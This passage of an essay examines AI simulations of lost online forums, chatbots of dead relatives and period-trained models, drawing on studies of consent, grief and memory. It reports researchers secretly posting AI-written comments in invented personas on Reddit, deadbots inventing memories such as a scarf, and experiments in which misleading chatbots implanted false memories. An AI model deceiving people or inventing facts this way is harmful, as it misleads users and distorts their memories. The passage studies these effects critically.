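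Giving every member equal weight would correct the result on advertising, but it would misrepresent the experience of reading the forum, because visitors mostly read posts by regulars. Weighting by posts is therefore better for simulating that experience, while weighting by members is better for claims about what members thought. Neither method would recreate the argument between members. Some users of the simulation would hear one side and some the other, but none would see a newcomer lose her temper with a regular or a moderator step in.

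### Simulating the arguments

A maker could instead give each simulated member a separate persona and let them reply to one another. *ThreadBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested such systems by having them simulate discussions on Reddit, a large site of user-run forums, and comparing the results with real threads on 12 measures. These included how much comments repeat one another, how many tell personal stories, how often replies disagree, and how long the chains of replies grow. A system passed a measure if two statistical tests could not distinguish 150 simulated threads from 150 real ones.

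Neither of two earlier simulators passed more than 2 of the 12 measures in any subject area. Both opened comments with agreement more often than real users did, and one also opened with direct disagreement less often. In a real thread about signing in to a streaming service, one person explained a trick for using his parents' account from an hour away. Another told everyone to buy their own subscription and blamed account sharing for the rising price. In the simulated version, one user after another agreed that the app was being weird again.

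Yu and colleagues' own method did much better. With two newer models it passed between 58% and 100% of the measures, depending on the subject, though with GPT-4o mini it passed only 17% to 42%. In 78.7% of pairs, human judges could not reliably tell its thread from the real one. But the method copies the reply pattern and comment lengths of a real thread, so much of the realism comes from the original conversation. It also writes up to three drafts and combines the branches that best match statistics from real discussions. Even with this help, politeness and disagreement were among its least consistent measures.

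A simulation can also match a community's typical behaviour without predicting how its members would react to a particular event. For *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) collected 9,947 reactions from 207 Reddit communities to news about the Covid pandemic in 2020. They asked two of Google's Gemini models to write a comment on each article. When the prompt named the community, the newer model reproduced differences in average mood between communities much better. But on individual articles, the two models matched the community's attitude (positive, negative or neutral) only about 60% of the time, with or without the name. Random guesses matched it 40% of the time, and the most popular real comment matched it 68% of the time.

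A fuller prompt, which described the community and asked for step-by-step reasoning, made the models sarcastic about as often as real users but no better at choosing the right tone for a given article. The models used only 112 to 139 distinct tones, compared with 206 in the most popular real comments. A simulated Tianya built this way might capture a board's general mood but miss how it reacted to a particular scandal, and arguing about scandals was much of what people did there.

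Participants in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) noticed similar faults in AI-written group conversations, which they found more positive and generic than real ones, with less slang. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared Reddit with Moltbook, a social platform whose users are AI agents, and found that the agents wrote emotionally flatter posts and were more inclined to assert than to explore. In *Engaging the Public* (2024), Gigli, Montanari and Marsicano set up a conversation between simulations of Alexander Hamilton and Aaron Burr, who killed Hamilton in a duel in 1804. The simulations complimented each other and agreed to put personal differences aside. Gigli and colleagues call this "lack of conflictuality" a main shortcoming and partly blame the models' safety tuning.

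A simulation of Tianya that left out conflict would also leave out some of the harm its users did. When intimate photographs of the Hong Kong actor Edison Chen leaked in 2008, a Tianya discussion of them drew nearly 26 million page views, and users tried frantically to identify the women in the pictures, according to The China Project's *Tianya, once China’s most freewheeling social media site, might be dead*. A friendly simulated user who reminisced about those years without mentioning this would give a false picture of Tianya. But re-creating the hunt would subject the women to it again, and they are alive and may never have used the site.

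Simulating members as separate voices also has a drawback for former members. A chatbot that blends them all into one netizen misrepresents the group but is unlikely to be mistaken for anyone in it. A maker who wants to recreate a quarrel between two regulars has to imitate how each of them argued, and people who remember them may recognise them. A more accurate simulation of the community therefore comes closer to impersonating living people.

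### Speaking for a group

Even an accurate blend of voices would speak for people who did not ask it to. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff (1991) asks when it is legitimate to speak for others, especially those with less power than the speaker. She gives the example of Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who had written first-person accounts of the lives of Native women. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, Native writers asked Cameron to "move over", and she agreed. They objected that her books took up space in which Native women could have spoken for themselves, and they did not need to show that her accounts were wrong to make that objection.

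Former Tianya members could make the same complaint. They can still describe the forum in their own words, and a museum that installs a simulated netizen has less reason to invite them to do so. This objection is stronger than the one about false attribution because it applies even if the chatbot never attributes a sentence to a particular person.

Alcoff does not conclude that people should speak only for themselves, because refusing to speak for others can leave them unheard. Tianya's board for gay users, whose name means roughly "keeping you company along the way", opened in 1999 and closed in 2017. Feng (2017), in *Online haven for China’s LGBT community meets its end*, quotes a member who had met a partner there seven years earlier. If only former members may describe the board, and many keep quiet for their own safety, accounts of Tianya will leave it out.

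Alcoff therefore asks speakers to examine why they want to speak, how their social position affects the meaning of what they say, whether they will take responsibility for it, and its likely effects. A historian writing about the board can do all of this. The makers of a chatbot can explain their motives and social position, but they can hardly take responsibility for each sentence, because nobody reads it before the visitor does. They are still able to answer for the chatbot's design, including the decision to have it say "we".

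Labels do not fully prevent the problem. Townsend and Lupin point out that a person can gain the authority to represent a group by taking on the role without objection, as the representative, the group and the audience come to accept the arrangement. They contrast this with cases in which people treat someone as a group's spokesperson although neither that person nor the group agrees, sometimes despite protests. Even if a museum states clearly that its netizen represents nobody, visitors could still leave saying what "Tianya people" thought. The makers also can't claim that members have accepted the chatbot by not objecting, because most members don't know it exists.

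### Public posts and the audience they were meant for

Tianya's users may still have a claim over what happens to their posts, even though anyone could read most of them. According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss her illness with a specialist but not with her employer, even if the doctor would tell both the same thing.

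A post about a miscarriage on a health board in 2006 was written for other members, who knew the author's nickname and could offer sympathy. If a maker uses it to build a chatbot for museum visitors, the author is still the source, but the recipients, purpose and terms have changed. Zhou and colleagues' interviews show that people paid attention to such differences. The woman who avoided slang on Xiaonei was adapting to her audience, and she attributed the lively atmosphere of early forums partly to people being "less aware that chatting online could affect their real life". If she is right, the old posts have the frankness that attracts a simulator partly because their authors did not foresee this kind of use.

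A defender could reply that anyone who posted on a public site accepted that strangers would read it, perhaps for years. Historians also quote letters to newspapers without asking the writers' families. Nissenbaum accepts some new uses, depending on whether they serve the purposes of the original setting and the interests of those involved. On that test, learning from thousands of posts that people typed "GG" for "boy" seems harmless, but using someone's account of a miscarriage to make a simulated member's grief convincing does not, even if the model changes the wording.

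Some people also deleted their own posts. A post that the Wayback Machine saved in 2006 survives there even if its author deleted it from the forum in 2007. While Tianya was offline, nobody could compare a saved page with the live site to see which posts had been deleted. On Usenet, an older discussion network, people could ask archives not to keep a message by adding a line to it, but few web forums offered anything similar. When a whole board is deleted, however, its members may have had no say. Members of Tianya's gay board were upset that it closed, so bringing back its conversations might please many of them, but it could also expose them to relatives or employers who never knew they used it.

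RetroChat's aliases give these people some protection, but a story can identify someone without a name. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches, with customers' names replaced by numbers. New York Times reporters soon identified one customer, Thelma Arnold, a widow in Georgia, from her searches. Similarly, friends would easily recognise a couple from the board where they met and the year. Exact quotations add another risk if the forum reopens, because a reader can search for the words and find the original nickname. RetroChat reduces this risk by using the posts mainly as examples of style, though its makers do not report testing whether it repeats them.

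Aliases can also deny credit to people who would have liked it. One interviewee said that thinking up a standout nickname was "a big deal" because the sites offered only a few ready-made avatars. Some Tianya users became well-known authors through their posts. Replacing every name protects the woman on the health board but denies such writers credit. A maker can find out who would mind an alias only by asking them.

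Participants in the RetroChat study signed consent forms, could withdraw at any time, and had their chat logs erased after the analysis. Zhou and colleagues describe no similar arrangement for the people who wrote the Tianya posts. This is common in research on public web pages, and contacting thousands of pseudonymous authors would have been very difficult. But as a result, volunteers had more control over a half-hour chat than Tianya members had over years of posts.

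### Who could agree on behalf of a forum

Peng's *China's iconic Tianya Club forum returns after 2023 shutdown* (2026) reports that Tianya reopened on 1 June 2026 at a new address, initially with only selected popular posts. Its operators said that its store of original human writing would shine in the AI era. Southern Metropolis Daily's *天涯社区重启* (2026) ("Tianya restarts") reports that they also advertised for AI specialists, and that the old Tianya company still owns the historical data. Jiemian's *One of China's earliest internet forums is trying to come back* describes an arbitrated agreement with China Telecom on transferring that data. These arrangements were between companies. One former user told Southern Metropolis Daily that she hoped all her old posts would still be there.

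A company that owns a forum's database may be able to license it, but as with a dead writer's heirs, ownership doesn't show that the company knows what the members would have accepted. Some companies may not have the old posts at all. Xici Hutong, another early Chinese forum, reopened in July 2026 without them because a software developer had refused to hand over the database. China Newsweek's *停更5年后竟然重启，青春又回来了？* (2026) ("Back after five years offline: has our youth returned?") reports that the new owner had bought the company at a court auction. Such an owner could sell conversations with "old Xici" without having any text from its members.

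Moderators have a better claim to speak for members, at least while a forum is running. In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich admitted to secretly posting more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some of the comments were written in the voices of invented people, including a rape survivor. The forum's moderators complained publicly, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. The moderators could object on everyone's behalf because members already knew them and accepted their rules. That relationship ends when a forum closes. Former moderators may have lost touch with the members, and the people they once banned would be unlikely to accept them as representatives.

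Asking each member for permission would respect their different wishes, but it fails for shared material. Suppose a chatbot's maker finds 300 of a forum's 1,000 former members, and 270 agree. The maker can remove the posts of the 30 who refuse, but other people's replies will still quote them. The maker also cannot assume that the 700 missing members would have agreed at the same rate, since people who wanted to leave the forum behind are harder to find.

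The CARE principles, which are unrelated to the benchmark in Wen and colleagues' title, offer a more developed model of group consent. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published them in 2019 to guide the use of data about Indigenous peoples. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Supporters of open data had mostly focused on whether others could find and reuse it. The CARE principles add that a people should benefit from the use of its data and have the power to govern it. The Passamaquoddy people of Maine, for example, have worked with the Library of Congress on recordings that an anthropologist made of their ancestors in 1890. The Passamaquoddy added labels explaining how they want others to treat the songs and stories.

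The principles suggest asking whether former members gain anything from a community simulation, or only the company that sells access, and whether any former member can correct or stop it. Individual consent forms would not raise these questions, because each covers only one person's material.

But authority to control needs someone to exercise it. Indigenous peoples have governments or other recognised ways of making decisions, a right to self-determination, and a long history of outsiders taking their land and knowledge. Most forums had none of these. People joined with a few clicks, belonged to several at once, and left without telling anyone. Treating former members of a film forum as though they had the same kind of claim would trivialise the principles. It could also harm people within the group. A committee of the most active former members might consist largely of the ten regulars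 who already dominate the archive, and they would have authority over the migrant workers as well.

Volunteers who preserve fan fiction have found a workable compromise between group and individual consent. The Open Doors project, run by a nonprofit organisation of fans, moves stories from ageing websites to a larger archive. It first reaches an agreement with the person who runs the old site, then tries to contact the writers. Those it reaches can claim their stories, delete them, or leave them online anonymously. The method suits stories better than conversations, because removing one person's messages can make other people's replies hard to follow. The writers are also agreeing only to the copying of existing work, whereas members of a simulated community would have to consent without seeing in advance what the simulation would say.

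### Asking the people who were there

Other projects collect former members' own accounts instead of speaking for them. The Museum of the Lost Web, which Rosenberg created as an undergraduate thesis at the University of Southern California, gathers memories of online communities from roughly the two decades before social media took over. Anyone can contribute through a form. Some contributions are about large services such as Neopets and AOL's chat rooms, but most are about tiny single-interest sites, which a general-purpose language model is likely to have little information about.

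Contributors decide what to tell, so the museum addresses Alcoff's concern better than a simulated netizen does. They also write in the past tense, as adults looking back, so nobody mistakes their memories for the forum's own conversations. But the method is biased toward people who remember a forum fondly or vividly enough to fill in a form about it, and people whom a forum drove away may prefer not to revisit it. Rosenberg's emphasis on lasting friendships probably also encourages happier stories.

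Former members may also have records of a closed community. In *Distributed Memories*, Pintar describes the Gamer's Forum on CompuServe, an American online service that charged by the minute in the late 1980s and early 1990s. CompuServe archived little of its forums before it was sold to AOL in 1997. However, many users had saved money by using a program called TapCIS to download messages and read them offline, which left copies on floppy disks in basements across the country. Pintar plans to gather these copies, along with unfinished games that members wrote.

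Pintar had already simulated CompuServe herself in *CosmoServe*, a text adventure that won a competition in 1991, while the service was still running. The player is a programmer who must download a repair for faulty software from an imitation of CompuServe, while strangers send junk messages and the bill rises. Some players found the game so convincing that when a virus struck the simulated computer, they feared for their own. Pintar, a CompuServe member, wrote every line as a parody of a place she knew, and signed the work. The game therefore has an author, unlike RetroChat's netizen, though it still gives only one member's view of the forum. Pintar considers it a glimpse of a lost world, but she adds that "simulation is not really preservation".

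Collecting the disks will not solve the problem of getting consent from people who are absent. Pintar's own files include transcripts of public conferences and private chats, some of which record the experiences of women in a game world dominated by men. She went by the name Teela Brown and does not know most of the other people's real names, so it would be hard for her to ask their permission to share what they wrote to her.

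## What talking to a simulation does to memory and belief

Pintar can check her memories of CompuServe against her own files, but a 29-year-old Chinese woman who had spent six months talking to a simulation of her dead grandmother could not do the same. When she showed the chatbot an old photograph, it replied as her grandmother, saying that the day had been very windy and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck. The woman had no memory of this and wondered whether she had forgotten a real event, "or did the agent invent it?"

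### Mourners who build the simulation themselves

Her story comes from *Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026), a study based on interviews with 26 people in China who had used a deadbot for at least a month, 20 of them for six months or more. Half had simulated a grandparent, and seven had simulated a parent. Seventeen used Doubao, the general-purpose chatbot that also guides visitors in the Hubei museum, so most did not need a service made for mourners.

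Users supplied the material themselves and chose it carefully. The woman with the scarf gave the chatbot warm memories and her grandmother's regrets and illnesses, but left out anything she thought would shame the family. Some users corrected the chatbot. One woman told it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." Others made excuses for it, like the man who blamed his simulated uncle's memory lapses on old age.

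Li and Lan describe how users' memories changed over time. A chatbot that works from what its user has typed keeps returning to the same few episodes, and one 19-year-old felt that this had strengthened her memories of her grandmother. Memories could also become more favorable. The woman who had corrected her simulated father said she would gradually forget his stubborn and stern side "because I don't want my father to become like that".

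Laboratory research gives some reason to take this remark seriously. In 1994 Michael Anderson and two colleagues had people learn word pairs such as "fruit" and "orange", then practise recalling some of them. When people had practised only some of the fruits, they later found the others harder to recall than words from categories they had not practised at all. If something similar happens with memories of a father, going over his kindness every evening could make his temper harder to remember, though remembering a parent is very different from recalling a list of words.

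Chatbots began inventing memories once people talked to them about their present lives. A 20-year-old man showed his simulated grandfather new photographs of their village and felt "as if the deceased were still alive". His grandfather had left no words about what the chatbot was being shown, so it made something up.

The study gives good evidence that this confusion can happen but little evidence of how often. Li and Lan describe only one invented memory, the scarf, and do not say how many of the 26 people had similar doubts. They asked people about their memories but did not test those memories. They also recruited in online spaces where people discuss digital mourning, and acknowledge that this may explain why most of the sample liked deadbots.

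Many participants were also wary. One man feared becoming attached to a simulated friend and being hurt a second time. Illogical replies and factual errors tended to remind people what they were talking to. Better models will make fewer of these mistakes, so users will get fewer reminders, but the details these models invent, such as a scarf, will be no more accurate.

### Mnemonic distortion

A deadbot's false portrayals of a dead person can become part of a user's memory and shape the user's idea of that person. The Oxford philosopher Helena Ward named this problem mnemonic distortion in "Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion", published in *Philosophy & Technology* on 3 November 2026 and quoted at length in SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026). Ward classes it as an epistemic harm, meaning that it damages what someone knows. This can happen even when the conversation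 makes the user feel better.

A deadbot's replies mix things the dead person said, things they might have said and pure invention, all in the same style and apparently from the same speaker. Ward calls this boundary conflation and compares it to reading a biography of an author you know well. Because much of the book matches what you know, you believe the rest, including some invented passages that aren't marked as invented. In the same way, a simulated mother's familiar phrases make her unfamiliar claims more believable. Ward adds that people overrate the accuracy of language models, trust a source more when it responds to them, and may think less clearly while grieving.

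One objection is that memory was never a faithful recording, since people already imagine what a dead parent would say and absorb a sister's version of a family holiday. Ward grants this, but replies that a deadbot's distortions come in a form that the user did not write and cannot easily check. The reply works well for the sister, who was on the holiday or heard about it from someone who was, and who can be asked how she knows. Anyone who asked the simulated grandmother how she knew about the scarf would just get another fluent answer. The reply is weaker for imagination, because deadbot users write much of what goes into the simulation, although the woman in the study had not written the detail about the scarf.

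Some users say they want only closeness and do not treat a deadbot as a source of information. Ward answers that a generative system produces new claims whatever its user wants from it. One of Li and Lan's participants had felt guilty for thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She felt forgiven after talking to a simulation of her grandmother, though she said, "I know it is not real". She wanted comfort, but she may also have come away with a belief about how her grandmother would have responded, and that belief could well be true. Ward's charge is hardest to prove in a case like this, because the grandmother never faced the question. It is clearest for claims about past events, because there is a fact about whether they happened.

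Ward thinks the risk that deadbots will distort memory depends on their design. Fredbot, for example, only returns lines that Fredric Kurzweil wrote, so it cannot make up events, though its answers can still mislead.

### Experiments that plant false memories

Psychologists can test whether true details make people accept false ones. In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 adults short accounts of four events from their childhood, supposedly from a relative. Three were true, and the fourth, about getting lost in a shopping mall, was false. About a quarter of the participants came to remember the false event fully or in part. When other researchers repeated the study in 2023 with 123 people, 35% did. Stories from a simulated grandmother would also seem to come from a relative.

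Later experiments used chatbots. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* reports on one by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, in which 180 people read an article. Some then did nothing further, while others either read an honest or misleading summary or discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading summary gave people more false memories of the article, and the misleading chatbot gave them more still. This result is the most useful for judging simulations because it suggests that a falsehood distorts memory more in conversation than on a page.

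Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested chatbots as police interviewers. Two hundred people watched a video of a crime. A control group got no misleading questions, while the others answered a set of questions that included five with a false assumption. They answered either a written survey, a chatbot with a fixed script, or a chatbot running on a language model, which could agree with a mistaken answer and elaborate on it.

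The study's abstract, which Belshaw quotes in *So far, so dystopian*, reports that the language model produced over three times as many immediate false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey. It misled people on 36.4% of their answers, or nearly two of the five questions each on average. A week later, these people had as many false memories as before and were still more confident in them than the control group was in its own.

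In both experiments the researchers planted the falsehoods deliberately, but nobody tells a deadbot to mislead. Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, began instead with the mistakes that models make unprompted. When asked to summarise videos, models often left out important details, and most summaries of a video in which a car hits a pedestrian omitted the collision. People who watched the accident and later read a misleading AI summary remembered it much less accurately than those who read an accurate one. According to Monavista Daily (2026), a Russian news site, the study had 331 participants, who read the summary a day after watching the video. Those given a misleading summary got 44.8% of answers right, compared with 83.6% for those given an accurate one.

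These experiments measured memories of strangers, and of events that participants had seen or read about only once. A granddaughter who has known her grandmother for years would probably reject a claim that contradicted a clear memory. But she may not remember the weather on one afternoon in her childhood, so she would have no memory that contradicted an invented detail such as a scarf. The experimenters could also check each answer against the original video or article, which mourners usually cannot do.

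One way around this is to simulate people who are still alive. In *Can you really talk to the dead using AI?*, Nieto McAvoy (2025) describes how she and her colleagues tried deadbots of themselves. A living person can say at once that an event never happened. To measure the harm that Ward describes, researchers would also have to record mourners' memories before they start using a deadbot and again some months later.

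### When tone matters more than facts

Mourners could protect themselves by noticing false details, but the 16 bereaved people in Manning and colleagues' Zoom sessions cared more about tone than facts. They also cared about rhythm, and one complained that the messages were "too dry" and "too long", more like email than texting.

Participants also asked questions whose answers they didn't know, often about things they had forgotten or never learned. GPT-4 had only their own short descriptions to work from, so it could only guess. One participant was moved when a simulated family friend asked, "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and later wondered where the line had come from.

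Jack Manning, the University of Colorado Boulder doctoral candidate who led the study, had expected people to find the simulations creepy, but he told the university that "People thought it was amazing". *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) reports that emotional fit mattered more than perfect accuracy. The study supports that as a description of what people noticed, but it does not show that false details are harmless, because participants had supplied the main facts themselves and the researchers did not check the replies for accuracy. If mourners judge a reply by its tone, they may accept a false memory told warmly more readily than a true one told in the wrong voice.

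Each participant tried a version that spoke as the dead person and one that spoke about them, in random order. Most felt closer to the first-person version, and one woman said it gave her "the closure I needed so bad". Another preferred the third-person version of her mother because it "felt less like impersonating", and found the first-person one "almost too real". Another woman thought the third-person version was more like her grandmother, because its long descriptions happened to resemble the way her grandmother talked at people instead of with them.

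GPT-4 invented details even when it spoke about the dead in the third person. It told one woman that her grandmother "might have spoken about him with a slight shake of the head", and the woman found the gesture true to character. But the words "might have" marked the sentence as a guess, and a chatbot speaking as the grandmother could hardly use them about her own gestures. Third-person speech therefore makes it easier to be honest about uncertainty, even with users who address the narrator as their relative.

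Participants worried about dependence, more often for other people than for themselves. One feared that her brother, who was struggling with his grief, could "get addicted to trying to figure it out". The sessions were too short to show whether such fears are justified. The longer-term users in China were also wary of relying too much on their deadbots, and the woman with the scarf called hers a crutch that could support her "for a moment".

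### Two hundred and forty people and a model of 1930

Museum visitors who talk to a simulation of 1930 are unlikely to remember that year well, but most have beliefs about the past. Yakura and colleagues tested whether a period model could change one of these beliefs, that people used to be kinder and more honest. Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert found in 2023 that people consistently believe this, although decades of repeated surveys show little change in how people rate the morality of those around them. They called this the illusion of moral decline.

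The experiment had 240 participants from the United States and Britain. They first rated, from 1 to 7, how much people value "being kind, honest, nice, and good" today, and how much people did about 20 and about 100 years ago. The software then randomly assigned 121 of them to Talkie, the model trained on text up to 1930, and 119 to GPT-5.5, and told them which kind of model they had. After asking it a few questions, they played a guessing game. The model had already completed a set of sentences on moral questions, including one about a married woman who takes paid work although her husband could support her. Participants had to predict the verdict and the reason in each completion. They played one practice sentence and four others, with up to three attempts at each and a score after every attempt. Finally, they chatted freely with the model and gave the same ratings again.

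The researchers subtracted each person's rating of the past from their rating of the present. Someone who rates people today a 4 and people a century ago a 6 has a gap of −2, meaning they perceive a two-point decline. If their rating of the past drops to 5 after the conversation, the gap shrinks to −1.

| Average | Talkie | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of people 100 years ago, before | 5.49 | 5.54 |
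| Rating of people 100 years ago, after | 4.66 | 5.39 |
| Gap between today and 100 years ago, before | −0.80 | −0.61 |
| Gap between today and 100 years ago, after | 0.07 | −0.54 |
| Change in the gap (from unrounded figures) | 0.87 | 0.08 |

The two changes differ by 0.79 points, or 0.56 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a medium effect. A second question, about how well people live up to their values, gave a similar but smaller result, with changes of 0.82 and 0.21. The share who thought people value goodness less today than a century ago fell from 61.2% to 40.5% in the Talkie group and from 53.8% to 50.4% in the GPT-5.5 group.

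Participants came to think worse of the past, but their ratings of people today hardly changed in either group. The Talkie group agreed more strongly that the conversation had changed how they saw the past and present, but the groups hardly differed on whether it had made them reconsider their own values. One participant wrote, "It showed me morality is relative to the time you live in."

### Four conditions for trusting the result

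Yakura and colleagues set out four conditions that an experiment of this kind has to meet:

- *Historical grounding*: researchers know which texts the model rests on, and how far its views agree with other evidence from the period.
- *Temporal integrity*: no later information enters any part of the system that participants use, including its prompts and filters.
- *Interaction specification*: researchers record what participants saw and how they selected it, so that their own choices do not create the contrast they report.
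- *Comparative attribution*: the comparison group is similar enough to support the causal claim.

Their own study meets these conditions only partly, as they largely acknowledge. To check Talkie's historical grounding, they compared its answers with old opinion polls. Eight of the twelve sentences came from Gallup questions first asked between the 1930s and 1969, and Talkie took the same side as the public on five of them. Random guessing would match at least five of eight more than a third of the time. The polls were also taken after the model's cutoff, because no earlier ones exist for these topics. Temporal integrity is in doubt because Talkie learned to converse with help from Claude, a modern model.

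The researchers' choices also sharpened the contrast between the models. They generated 25 answers per sentence from each model, plus one more as a reference point, and picked a single answer for participants to predict. Talkie had given answers on both sides about euthanasia and smacking children. In 94 of its 300 initial answers, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side, so the researchers made it choose. In the end, the two models disagreed on ten of the twelve sentences.

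GPT-5.5, the comparison model, is larger and more capable than Talkie and writes differently, and its users had no reason to think they were talking to someone from the past. Participants who rate the people of 1926, spend 20 minutes with "1930-AI" and then answer the same question again may also guess that the researchers expect a different answer. Yakura and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to the whole experience, not to the training cutoff alone. The model that shares Talkie's design but was trained on the modern web would be a closer comparison.

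### Why the new belief may be no better founded

Even if the experiment met all four conditions, it would show that talking to a period model changes beliefs about the past, but not that it improves them. No survey measured how much people valued kindness in the 1920s, so the participants' answers cannot be checked against a correct one. Mastroianni and Gilbert's evidence makes a steep decline unlikely, so the Talkie group's average gap of almost zero may be closer to the truth, although people can move towards the truth for poor reasons.

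The ratings were about kindness and honesty, but the sentences were about subjects such as interracial marriage, abortion, the death penalty and whether a school should employ an openly gay teacher. Talkie's fixed answer on interracial marriage was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". A reader can fairly conclude from this that racist opinions were common in print, but not whether people returned lost purses or looked after sick neighbours. Twelve sentences about those subjects might have made the past look better. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that the topics participants asked about, such as women's rights and racial equality, may have driven part of the change.

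If Talkie's makers had exaggerated the bigotry in its sources, participants would probably have lowered their opinion of the past further, and the researchers would have recorded a greater reduction in the illusion, even though the model was less faithful to those sources. This is a real possibility, since models already tend to exaggerate whatever makes old prose look old.

Participants who understood the model better did not change their beliefs much more than others. The correlation between how well they predicted its answers and how far their beliefs moved was only 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Ratings of people 20 years ago also fell more in the Talkie group, from 5.62 to 5.24, although the model has no information about 2006. The researchers suggest that participants who had lowered their opinion of 1926 adjusted their ratings of the years in between to fit.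 That is a reasonable way to keep beliefs consistent, but it means that the conversation affected beliefs about a period it did not cover.

### What this means for visitors and pupils

Yakura and colleagues propose putting period models in museums and classrooms, where learners could question the past, but they did not test the models in either setting. They paid their adult participants, told them plainly what the model was, and rewarded attention with a bonus for the best guessers. Afterwards, they explained that the models' answers were not the researchers' views. A museum visitor may leave after two minutes without hearing any explanation. The researchers also measured beliefs only minutes after the conversation, so it is unknown whether the change lasted until the next day, even in the paid adults.

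The evidence from mourners does not apply equally to all simulations either. An invented scene can mix with the real memories of a deadbot user, or of someone who lived through what a simulation recreates, such as the early internet users who had flashbacks while chatting with RetroChat. Visitors who meet a simulated Darwin have no memories of him to distort, but they risk acquiring a false belief. That belief can at least be corrected from Darwin's published letters and books, while a false memory of the grandmother's scarf can't be checked against any archive.

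Pupils most resemble the participants in Pataranutaporn's experiment, who read an article and then discussed it with a chatbot. A class that reads a textbook page on natural selection and then questions a simulated Darwin might later remember the simulation's mistakes as part of the page. This prediction is based on a chatbot that researchers built to mislead, and a good classroom simulation should make far fewer errors. But psychologists have found that young children are more suggestible than adults, so primary school pupils may be less able to resist the errors that remain.

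Society could also come to share an invented past. Hoskins (2024), in *AI and memory*, argues that generative AI can produce, through conversation, a past that nobody ever remembered. A shared false belief about a public figure would depend on the simulation telling everyone the same thing. Different anecdotes invented for each visitor may not have this effect, but if every class meets the same uplifting Anne Frank, thousands of pupils could leave school with the same wrong impression of her.

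## Whether a simulation can replace the record

Pupils who leave school with the wrong impression of Anne Frank can still correct it by reading her diary. That remedy works only while people keep the diary, find it and read it, and some critics fear that simulations will gradually take the record's place. This could happen in four ways:

- *Readers switch.* People ask the chatbot and never open the source.
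- *The trail disappears.* People get answers that they cannot follow back to any document.
- *Inventions get in.* Generated text and images enter archives, and later models train on them.
- *Money moves.* Institutions pay for simulations instead of preservation.

Each could happen without the others. An archive might preserve every letter but lose its readers, or it might unknowingly give its readers forgeries.

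### Readers who stop at the answer

The closest measurements of readers switching concern search engines, which now answer many questions themselves. In May 2024 Google began showing American users AI Overviews, machine-written summaries that appear above the usual links. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates the effect on Wikipedia by comparing visits from search engines to 499,927 English articles and their German versions, before and after the launch. The German versions serve as a comparison because Google had not yet switched the feature on by default in Germany.

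Average monthly visits to an English article fell from 4,222.1 to 3,559.1, or 15.7%. Visits to the German articles also fell, from 624.45 to 556.75, so some of the English decline must have had other causes. Dividing one change by the other removes the shared part:

(3,559.1 / 4,222.1) / (556.75 / 624.45) = 0.9455

English articles therefore lost 5.45% of their search visits relative to German ones, and the researchers' full statistical model gives the same figure. A comparison with French articles gives 4.82%. The researchers estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month. Seeing a summary probably had a larger effect than these averages suggest, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's visits come from the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes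 the use of search referrals as a measure.

Museums seem to have the same problem. Downs and Unitt (2025), in *The Impact of AI Overviews in the Cultural Sector*, estimated that search traffic to 100 British cultural organisations fell by 10% in the first seven months of 2025, after rising by 30% a year earlier. Introductory articles, visitor information and some online collections lost the most, while event pages held up better. The figures come from a marketing tool, and without a comparison group they cannot separate the effect of AI summaries from other causes. Downs and Unitt also work for a consultancy that advises such organisations.

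None of this research involved a simulated person. Someone who types a question into a search engine might well have clicked on a link, but most museum visitors who chat with a simulated Darwin for two minutes would never have read his letters. The chatbot is more likely to replace the letters for a pupil writing an essay, because her teacher would otherwise have sent her to read them.

Chatbots also send some people to the record. In Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues (2026), *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory*, Robert Ehrenreich and Michael Haley Goldman report that visits from ChatGPT to the US Holocaust museum's online encyclopedia rose dramatically in 2025. They add that the museum cannot count the people who saw its link but found the chatbot's summary sufficient and did not click.

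### What those readers would learn

If people do stop at the chatbot's answer and don't check the record, the quality of that answer matters a great deal. The historian Alison Landsberg uses "prosthetic memory" for the sense of having lived through an event that people can get from a film or a museum. In *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*, Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025) ask whether chatbots can instead contribute to "prosthetic denial", their term for the erasure or distortion of atrocities through AI.

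In November 2024 they put nine questions about each of four atrocities to five models, in English and in one other relevant language. Many of the questions repeated deniers' claims, such as that the camp at Auschwitz used Zyklon B only for disinfection. Experts had written the expected answers beforehand. The models got 37 of 370 answers wrong, and about half of those were in Khmer:

| Subject | Wrong answers | Answers in total |
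|---|---|---|
| Holodomor (famine in Ukraine, 1932–33) | 2 | 90 |
| Holocaust | 5 | 90 |
| Genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda | 10 | 90 |
| Cambodian genocide, in English | 2 | 45 |
| Cambodian genocide, in Khmer | 18 | 55 |

Some of the Khmer answers blamed the Vietnamese for the killings or described the Khmer Rouge as patriots who had made minor mistakes. Khmer accounts for only about 0.12% of text on the web, so the models had little Khmer text to train on. Scarcity can't fully explain these answers, though, because the models did about as well in Ukrainian, which accounts for 0.44%, as in English.

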